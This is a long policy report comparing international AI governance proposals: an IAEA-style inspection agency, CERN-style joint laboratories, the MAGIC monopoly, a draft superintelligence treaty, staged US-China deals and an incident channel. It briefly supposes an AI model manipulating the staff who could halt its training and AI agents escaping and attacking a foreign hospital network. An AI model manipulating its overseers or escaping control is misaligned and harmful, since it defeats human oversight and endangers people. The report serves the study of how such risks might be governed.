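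The agency's voting rule would matter a great deal. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its lists. The IAEA's Board can decide most questions by majority. But as permanent members of the Security Council, the United States and China could veto any penalty against them for breaking an AI agreement. Penalties agreed beforehand, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access, would not need the Council's approval.

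### Private companies and trade secrets

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead AI development. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. According to Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) wants AI companies to engage with it, but it can't make a company in San Francisco submit its test results for review.

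Inspecting AI developers is difficult mainly because no law requires them to admit inspectors. Private companies also run chemical plants and nuclear power stations, and international inspectors visit them because governments signed treaties and then required their companies to let inspectors in. The United States could do the same for AI developers. Speed is a harder problem, since a company can release a new model in the time it takes a treaty body to arrange its next meeting.

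Inspections could also become a form of spying. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, an inspector might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what software they run. The same facts would show how quickly a country could expand its computing power, and perhaps which sites are used for the army's work. Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. AI tools that detect cheating can also reveal secrets from harmless-looking reports, so the inspected country shares less. Opponents of the agreement use the added doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

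In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt and how much spying a government could accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Daley would design monitoring to show an inspector whether a run complied while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected side would be able to see what the inspector collected. Researchers have shown that they can measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not that the method would work against a national intelligence service. Daley also wants joint technical trials before negotiators commit to fixed positions. Scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear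 test-ban treaty worked together for two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

### Time

The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before states signed the NPT. The model agreement for comprehensive inspections followed in the early 1970s. If governments founded an AI agency in 2027 and moved at the same pace, they would sign the main treaty in 2038. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers long before then.

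Belfield sees the IAEA's slow start as encouraging because it shows that an agency can begin with modest powers. The first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Today 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the agency, and inspections can be highly intrusive. He admits that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to build. Building an agency gradually is reasonable, but probably too slow for frontier AI.

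Governments have sometimes moved faster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and were inspecting each other's bases the following July. But negotiations had begun in 1981, and missiles are easier to count than operations on a chip. Trager and colleagues thought countries could agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit, and suggested a small group of countries could start without waiting for the rest.

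A small group could also agree in advance on what would happen at each milestone. It might begin with a shared register of chips, start remote monitoring when several developers passed a compute threshold, and send inspectors when a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. The members would still have to hire the inspectors and test their equipment beforehand, so that inspections could start when the milestone was reached.

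## A joint laboratory on the model of CERN

A joint laboratory would build AI itself, with several states sharing the cost as they have at CERN for decades. An inspection agency could find out that a company was training a dangerous model, but it wouldn't build a safer one.

### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens recall that Europe was losing its best scientists to the United States and that no European country could match the American or Soviet effort alone.

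Each member's contribution depends mainly on its national income. Together the members pay roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, so a country with 10 percent of their combined income pays about 120 million and a country with 1 percent pays about 12 million. Each has one vote on the governing Council, where each country has a scientist and a government representative. Members commit for at least seven years, which lets CERN plan machines that take decades to build and use.

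CERN's member states share a set of particle accelerators. Most of the physicists who use them work for universities elsewhere and take home what they learn. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. This openness made it easier to work with rivals, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967.

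CERN builds things but doesn't regulate anyone. It can't inspect a physics laboratory in Chicago or stop China from building a rival to its next collider, as China is considering doing. A joint AI laboratory with the same powers couldn't impose duties on OpenAI or DeepSeek.

### Three projects with one name

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who wanted well-funded basic research with results shared globally. People now use the name for a public research centre, for a joint project on AI safety, and for a single secure project with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The best-known plan for a monopoly is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

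| | Public research centre | Joint safety project | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | EU, member governments and companies | Member governments, with models and compute from developers | Member states |
| Who has access | Members, according to their tier, and licensed companies | Approved researchers | A small vetted staff, while all members share the benefits |
| What it publishes | Most research, and the weights of less dangerous models | Safety findings, after a security check | Only results that pass a security check |
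| What outsiders may still do | Anything the law already allows | Anything the law already allows | Build specialised systems and train below a compute threshold |

### A public research centre for Europe

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, give a detailed plan for a European centre in *Building CERN for AI*. They estimate that the centre would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The money would come from the EU, national governments and companies, and later also from licensing models and renting out spare computing power. Hoos and Irgens point out that CERN takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests. The think tank's plan would try to protect the centre's decisions by limiting companies to an advisory role.

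The founding members would include EU countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes weighted partly by how much they paid, and could see sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and get cloud products and access to research that is less sensitive. At least a quarter of the centre's compute and staff spending would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a neural network.

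Access to the centre's models would tighten as the models passed capability thresholds. The centre would publish the weights of its early models. Once publication became too risky, it would license weights to vetted companies, and at the highest level it would keep the weights and run the models for customers itself. Petropoulos and colleagues don't say what scores would move a model from one level to the next. The centre would have to set the first threshold cautiously, since publishing weights is nearly irreversible.

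The European Commission's version is much smaller. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a CERN for AI in July 2024, and the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. RAISE links existing centres across Europe and has no central laboratory. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, its core is €107 million in research grants, about a third of one percent of what the think tank thinks a real centre needs. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) reported that RAISE was still a pilot in June 2026. The Commission plans to develop it further under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. In October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others made the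 first pledges under a scheme for donating resources such as models, computing power and data.

The Commission has also compared its planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres, to a CERN for AI. In July 2026 it opened a €30 billion call for up to seven of them. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) put the EU's planned investment at €10 billion. Both figures can be right, because the EU may not yet have committed all the money it plans to invest.

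Hoos and Irgens argue that none of this resembles CERN, which has a treaty, a single main site and protected long-term funding. In *The RAISE trilemma*, a press release from October 2025, the Centre for Future Generations complained that the Commission was trying to do too many things at once in its strategy. The Centre wanted the Commission to choose between giving academics computing power, funding ambitious outside projects, and building a true frontier laboratory with its own staff.

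In early December 2026, seven European countries launched something closer to that laboratory, a non-profit in Paris called the European Future AI Lab. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it will combine public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of work. The private commitments average €160 million a year, about an eighth of CERN's budget.

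### A joint project for safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Its researchers would study how to make advanced AI safe, using computing power and models that developers agreed to provide. The project would cost far less than a frontier laboratory because it wouldn't have to train the most advanced models itself. But a developer could withhold its newest model, which would leave the researchers studying the problems of older ones.

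*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint safety project could spread technology with military uses among its members, and that leading companies might do less safety research of their own. It recommends restricting membership, protecting information, and giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles.

Publishing safety research can also be risky. The MAGIC proposal gives the example of a method that gets the same ability from a smaller neural network. Researchers might develop it to rely less on networks that nobody understands, but a company could use it to make its largest model much more capable. A safety project would therefore need somebody to review results before publication, and it couldn't promise to publish everything the way CERN does.

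### MAGIC's monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one institution should be allowed to develop advanced AI. Training runs above one compute threshold would need close national oversight, and runs above a higher threshold, which they suggest setting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would be illegal outside MAGIC. Cloud companies would block illegal runs, and members would refuse to export AI chips to countries that didn't comply.

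Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as those that already existed, such as GPT-4, and try to make them provably safe. They would move slowly to more capable models only after succeeding, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. MAGIC would first give its members scientific results from specialised systems, perhaps new medical treatments, and would share the profits from general-purpose AI much later. Outsiders could still build systems for tasks such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud.

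The suggested threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was already low in 2023. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 20 times as much. About 430 of Nvidia's B200 chips could now reach the threshold in a month. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it as algorithms improved. If training became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the threshold would fall to 6.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP after three years, which 28 B200s could reach in a month. Many universities could afford that many chips, so enforcing the monopoly would take far more inspections than enforcing a rule for frontier developers.

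Other proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one by Tolga Bilge in which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Another, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, bases its limits on levels of risk. A joint laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level, and all development would stop at an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety methods existed.

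Belfield proposes a less sweeping way to centralise development, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. It would not ban private training runs, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, which would pass them on once it had moved to the next generation. He excludes China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high. CERN's scientists could work with the Soviet Union partly because particle physics, unlike frontier AI, had little direct military use.

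### Funding by phase

CERN has grown one accelerator at a time, with a separate decision to fund each. The next one would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, mostly paid from the regular budget, and CERN expects its Council to consider approving it around 2028.

Belfield would fund his partnership in a similar way. Members would first order next-generation chips, because other buyers would already have taken the current ones. They would build a cluster, train one frontier model as a pilot, and pay for a larger cluster only if the pilot succeeded. They would make this decision again every one or two years.

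Suppose the pilot costs $5 billion, the second cluster $20 billion and the third $75 billion, and each stage has a 60 percent chance of earning funding for the next. The expected cost is 5 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.36 × 75 = $44 billion, compared with $100 billion if members commit to everything at the start. But if members release money whenever a model is impressive, the staff have a reason to push its abilities and play down its faults, so members could also require evidence of safety and security.

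The Centre for Future Generations proposes checkpoints for the laboratory's research programmes, which would each last five to seven years. A programme director would spend three months defending the idea to experts before receiving full funding, and outside reviewers would check progress at agreed points. The laboratory's members would also agree beforehand on changes to its governance that certain developments would trigger. If its models became dangerous enough, for example, the laboratory might have to introduce security clearances or move more work to one site.

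### Reports, halts and checkpoints

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) works out how milestones could control development inside a single US government project, without taking a position on whether that project should exist. An international laboratory could adopt most of the same rules.

Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever they increased "effective compute" by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations, which avoids some of the problems with a fixed compute threshold. OpenAI's safety framework, as the paper describes it, called for new tests at every doubling, while Anthropic used a factor of four and Google DeepMind a factor of six. If a project increased its effective compute a hundredfold,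 those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

To give early warning, the project would require staff to report abilities that fell short of those requiring a halt. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

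Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The halt would last only about an hour unless senior staff approved a longer one, and the project's board would make the final decision. A saboteur could misuse this power, but the time limit would restrict how long they could stop training without senior approval.

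A supermajority of the board would also have to approve four steps in a model's development: starting pretraining, moving on to later training, using the model internally, and giving it access to more systems or data. Before each vote, the developers would present a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

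A single project could stick to these rules more easily than competing companies, since no domestic rival would overtake it during a pause, though a foreign one might. Members of an international board could also vote for their countries' interests instead of judging the evidence. It would help to seat technical experts on the board and have government representatives decide only on money and strategy, but a vote to halt the world's most advanced AI project would be political even if experts cast it.

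### Concentration of power

Whoever controlled the only project able to build the most advanced AI could use it against rivals, other countries or their own citizens. Belfield acknowledges that his proposed partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, but he argues that the cost of training is concentrating power anyway, and that allies and companies would at least have to discuss major decisions. Involving several governments would also make it harder for a leader to plan a surprise attack in secret. He adds that Congress and the courts would need strong oversight powers.

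This is a reasonable case for including allies in a government project, but a weaker case for having only one project. Today a government can regulate four companies, and customers can leave one for another. If governments own the only project, they have to regulate themselves. Belfield also expects the United States to make the final decisions, consulting its allies but not giving them formal votes. Allies could leave in protest, but few would risk it because they could lose access to the most powerful technology in the world, a much greater loss than the collider a country gives up by leaving CERN.

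MAGIC would offer membership to every country, which should make it more legitimate than an American project. But Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how members would vote or remove its leaders, and its secrecy would make abuse hard to notice. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the problem as outside the paper's scope, though the whistleblower protections and independent auditors the paper proposes would help a little.

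### Secrecy and shared mistakes

MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a project with 130,000 people can keep a secret. The project mostly kept its work from the public, but Belfield mentions that Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, the rival that most wanted them.

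Strict security would also make it harder to hire. Belfield describes staff who work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones and need permission to attend a conference abroad. Secrecy can also let false beliefs survive, as when American officials in the Cold War overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. The Centre for Future Generations would limit secrecy to the most sensitive programmes and publish safety assessments. This seems a sensible compromise for a research centre, but a project with a monopoly would have much more to hide.

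A single project could also choose a flawed way of training models, and no competitor would be trying another. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

Whether several laboratories are safer than one depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of relying on a flawed safety method. With five laboratories, the chance that all of them are wrong is one in 100,000, so at least one will almost certainly find a method that works. But if one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one laboratory builds it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. This is a reason to have many groups do research but only a few train the most dangerous models.

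### Cost and the companies' lead

CERN's yearly budget is roughly $1.5 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in less than a week by July 2026. Even the €30 to €35 billion plan, at eight or nine times CERN's yearly spending, would be small compared with the companies' investments. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Belfield thought a frontier cluster might cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and warned that the F-35 fighter, an American project of similar scale that shared costs with allies, became notorious for delays and overspending.

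Training a single large model is more affordable. Suppose a B200 costs €50,000, including its share of the building and power supply. If the European Future AI Lab spent its whole €800 million on chips, it could buy 16,000 of them and complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 80 days. That run would be larger than those behind most of the 2026 Claude models. But the lab would have no money left for staff, electricity or the many experiments needed to learn how to train a good model, and the companies keep the results of their own experiments secret.

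Petropoulos and colleagues argued in early 2025 that Europe shouldn't give up, because DeepSeek had just built a strong model with relatively few resources. That is encouraging for a laboratory meant to make reliable AI for hospitals or power grids, which doesn't need to be first, but a laboratory meant to guide the development of superintelligence can't do that job if it is a year behind.

The laboratory would also have to start quickly. CERN's founders signed their treaty in 1953, but its first accelerator didn't start operating until 1957. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid a new treaty by using an existing EU legal form, the Joint Undertaking, which allowed the EU's supercomputing partnership to start work ten months after it was proposed. MAGIC couldn't avoid a treaty this way, because its monopoly depends on countries outside the EU agreeing to a ban.

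A project with a monopoly would probably have to absorb the companies' staff and models to catch up. Belfield thinks that buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition, so he would offer them a share of the profits. The companies might accept if they could no longer buy the best chips elsewhere. MAGIC's ban on new training runs would not by itself take away the models they already have.

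## Agreements that move to international control in stages

MAGIC's monopoly resembles an American plan for atomic energy. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect less dangerous uses, and do its own research so that its staff knew as much as anyone who tried to deceive them.

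The Baruch Plan would have taken effect in stages. An international authority would survey the world's uranium and then take control of mines and plants, and the United States would share its secrets as each stage required them. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of the roughly nine it had only after the controls and punishments were working.

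### Control first or disarmament first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and would work out the controls afterwards.

Each government had proposed the order of steps that was safer for itself. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its territory and to give up its bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs and then rely on a Soviet promise that nobody could yet check.

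Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which usually lost votes at the UN, refused. At the end of December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. By 1948 the Soviet government was willing to let the ban and the controls start together, but the two sides still disagreed about what inspectors could see. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

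A better order of stages might not have saved the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the United States tested two of its own in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The plan also had no agreed way to tell when a stage was complete, so the Soviet Union had reason to fear that the last stage would never come. A milestone that both sides could check would have answered that objection, but not the others.

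### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, is the most detailed AI proposal of this kind and contains a complete treaty text. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead it, and it would mainly limit the amount of compute used for training.

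| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval beforehand, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

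The ban starts below the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Further training has a lower limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can stop people from making the models much more capable.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires far more intrusive inspections. This is a serious objection to any plan that waits for a model to reach a capability threshold. However, acting earlier means banning many models that would have been harmless.

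American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any run between the two main limits. A technical body would monitor the run and could pause it. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee this body, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's head could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries accepted it.

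This draft gives both powers a veto over nearly everything, whereas Baruch refused the Soviet Union a veto over punishment. The vetoes make the agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce. The Council approves surprise inspections and acts by consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence services and on the threat of "protective actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. These actions start with diplomacy and sanctions, and the last resort is a narrowly targeted military strike.

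### Tracking chips and banning research

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. Officials would begin with the largest clusters. The training times below assume the chips run at full speed, and real training would take two or three times as long.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | When officials register it |
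|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Officials would therefore reach all but the largest clusters before the chips could finish a forbidden training run, and the largest are too big to hide. The schedule doesn't quite fit the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit.

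Better algorithms would weaken these limits too. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in three years 16 chips could do in 27 days what takes them two years today. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

The draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also treat an unfamiliar method in an approved training run as a sign of banned work. This is still the weakest part of the agreement, because satellites that can find a data centre by its heat can't detect a researcher working out an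 idea on paper.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could face protective actions afterwards. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, so a determined country might ignore these terms too.

### Six stages without triggers

Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign this agreement today. Appendix C of their paper describes how governments might gradually move toward signing it.

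| Stage | What the United States, China and later others do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure; start tracking chips |
| 2 | Open secure channels between officials; exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems; announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | Negotiate binding limits and test ways to check how chips are used |
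| 4 | Put the full agreement into force |
| 5 | Use the time to solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue what people intend) and prepare society |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely |

The appendix presents this as a hypothetical scenario and doesn't specify any event that would end one stage and begin the next. Progress depends on political will, which a frightening accident could create but which might never develop.

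Negotiators could add two kinds of trigger. The first would start a stage once the countries were ready for it. For example, stage 3 could begin after two annual exchanges of reports in which neither side found a false one, and stage 4 after joint trials in which inspectors caught nine out of ten staged violations. But AI might become dangerous before the countries were ready, so the agreement would also need a second trigger, a capability threshold that brought the later limits forward. If AI crossed that threshold before the inspection equipment was ready, the countries could use a cruder measure, such as switching off most of their chips.

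### A treaty whose duties wait for a threshold

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has two triggers. When a model passes a compute threshold, its developer must accept audits of the model and of the developer's security and governance. Development may continue unless the auditors find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, in which case the government must make sure it pauses.

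National AI safety institutes would make both decisions. They would set and revise the threshold, choose how to count compute, and test models at intervals during development. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would not exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a specific threshold. The thresholds in the other proposals they review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a factor of 10,000, so agreeing on one would take real negotiation.

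If technical staff make these decisions, diplomats don't have to argue over each model. But secrecy rules may limit an institute's deepest tests to models from its own country. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, though five organisations together did similar work. The American institute now reports informally to the White House. In practice, each government would be judging its own companies, and the other would have to trust the result.

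"Unacceptable" also needs a definition. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, wants tests that would plainly convince policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove safety instead. Righetti's approach would rarely pause a harmless model but might miss a dangerous one, while requiring proof of safety could pause nearly every frontier model, because nobody yet knows how to prove that one is safe.

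### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a writer who contributed to it, describes these stages:

1. In the late 2020s the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.
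2. From the early 2030s companies train stronger models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and use these models, under heavy guard, to work on alignment and other problems.
4. Around 2040, once they are very confident in the results, they let aligned AI hold a final veto over acts such as launching nuclear weapons, and later allow superintelligence.

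The later steps here depend on what AI can do and how well people can control it, unlike the six stages in Appendix C. The dates are only the group's guesses about when those conditions will be met.

The plan doesn't aim for the longest possible delay, because the deal might not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The group assumes each country will cheat as much as it can. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive lead.

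That estimate may be too optimistic. If a country had 2 million H100s, the missing 1.5 percent would be 30,000, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three months. A run that size is 100 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The main reason to expect a secret project to be slow is that it would also need chips for experiments. But Plan A would publish nearly all AI research, so the project could copy many of the results.

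The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout at each other until China gives in. A treaty is supposed to replace such bargaining with rules. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and thought that even a deal without one would improve on the present.

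The critique also doubts that China would want such an intrusive deal. Plan A assumes that China will believe it is losing, but China leads in batteries, robots and electricity, and its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI is fatal. The plan's author accepted that this would weaken China's motive, and added that the United States would have more reason to sign if China were catching up.

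Another objection is that inspectors who can see what every large data centre is doing could also read what people ask their AI systems. Plan A would fully protect the privacy of consumers' AI use on only 100,000 H100s' worth of chips worldwide. Its author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of chips were protected.

### Beginning at home

*AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious national regulation. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it might be better to reverse the order. It recommended that the United States begin with its own companies, using the four options for domestic pacing, and move to an international version as early as it could. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo similarly says that the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it.

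The United States would accept limits before China had promised anything, which changes the question that divided Baruch and Gromyko. China would therefore have less reason to suspect a trick. The United States could take this risk because it is ahead and could speed up again. National rules would also give both governments practice with audits.

The rules would have to change when China joined. The group expects the two governments to take longer to agree on auditors than one would take to appoint them, and to want more access to each other's data centres. They would also need equipment that can withstand tampering by a state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install simple monitoring hardware and build a shared data centre, trusted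 by both sides, to check sensitive records without revealing them. The AI Futures Project warns that without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to prove that it wasn't using them.

Amodei also starts at home. His plan of September 2026 has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
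3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and he names no event that would start the third step. In November he described that step as working with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. China might compare this to the Baruch Plan, since the United States would keep its main advantage throughout. Amodei would answer that democracies can't risk letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. Both views are reasonable, so the chip controls would probably be the hardest part of any negotiation.

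### The incident channel

The US and Chinese governments took a small step in September, when they agreed after a three-day summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The next talks were due by November.

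Such a channel belongs to stage 2 of the scheme in Appendix C. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital network, for example, American officials could explain within hours that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't limit training runs, and the published statements don't define an incident or require either side to report one. Requiring each side to report certain listed events within a day, such as an agent breaking into a foreign system, would turn the channel into a modest milestone rule.

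The talks also need the right people. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that the United States sent technical experts to the AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

### What makes a stage hold

A stage is stable if each side can see whether the other is complying, gains more by continuing than by cheating, and has time to respond if the other side cheats. The Baruch Plan met these conditions much better for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

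How much a country gains from complying depends on how long it expects the agreement to last. Suppose that each year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to a country, a year of racing while its rival holds back is worth 4, and a year in which both race is worth 1. The agreement has T years left, and a cheater goes unnoticed for d years before its rival starts racing too. Complying is worth 3T and cheating is worth 4d + (T − d), so cheating pays only if

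d > 2T/3

If an agreement had nine years left, a country would have to cheat undetected for more than six years to benefit, but one year would be enough if only 18 months were left. Members therefore have a reason to cheat if everyone expects the agreement to collapse, and a reason to wait if its next stage is valuable. Plan A's rising ceiling adds to the reason to wait, because both countries get better AI every year without racing.

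This calculation assumes that a rival can catch up after it notices. If a head start in superintelligence is permanent, inspectors must detect the cheating and governments must act before the cheater finishes. Suppose detection takes 30 days and a response takes another 60. By the chip schedule above, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need at least 117 days for a forbidden run, so the other side could stop it. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could finish in about 12 days, before inspectors detected it.

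Long stages are risky, according to the AI Futures Project, because factories keep making chips while an agreement holds back research. If the agreement then broke down, both countries could use all those chips to race, and progress might be faster than if they had never signed. Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own in return. One version would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could more easily reach them.

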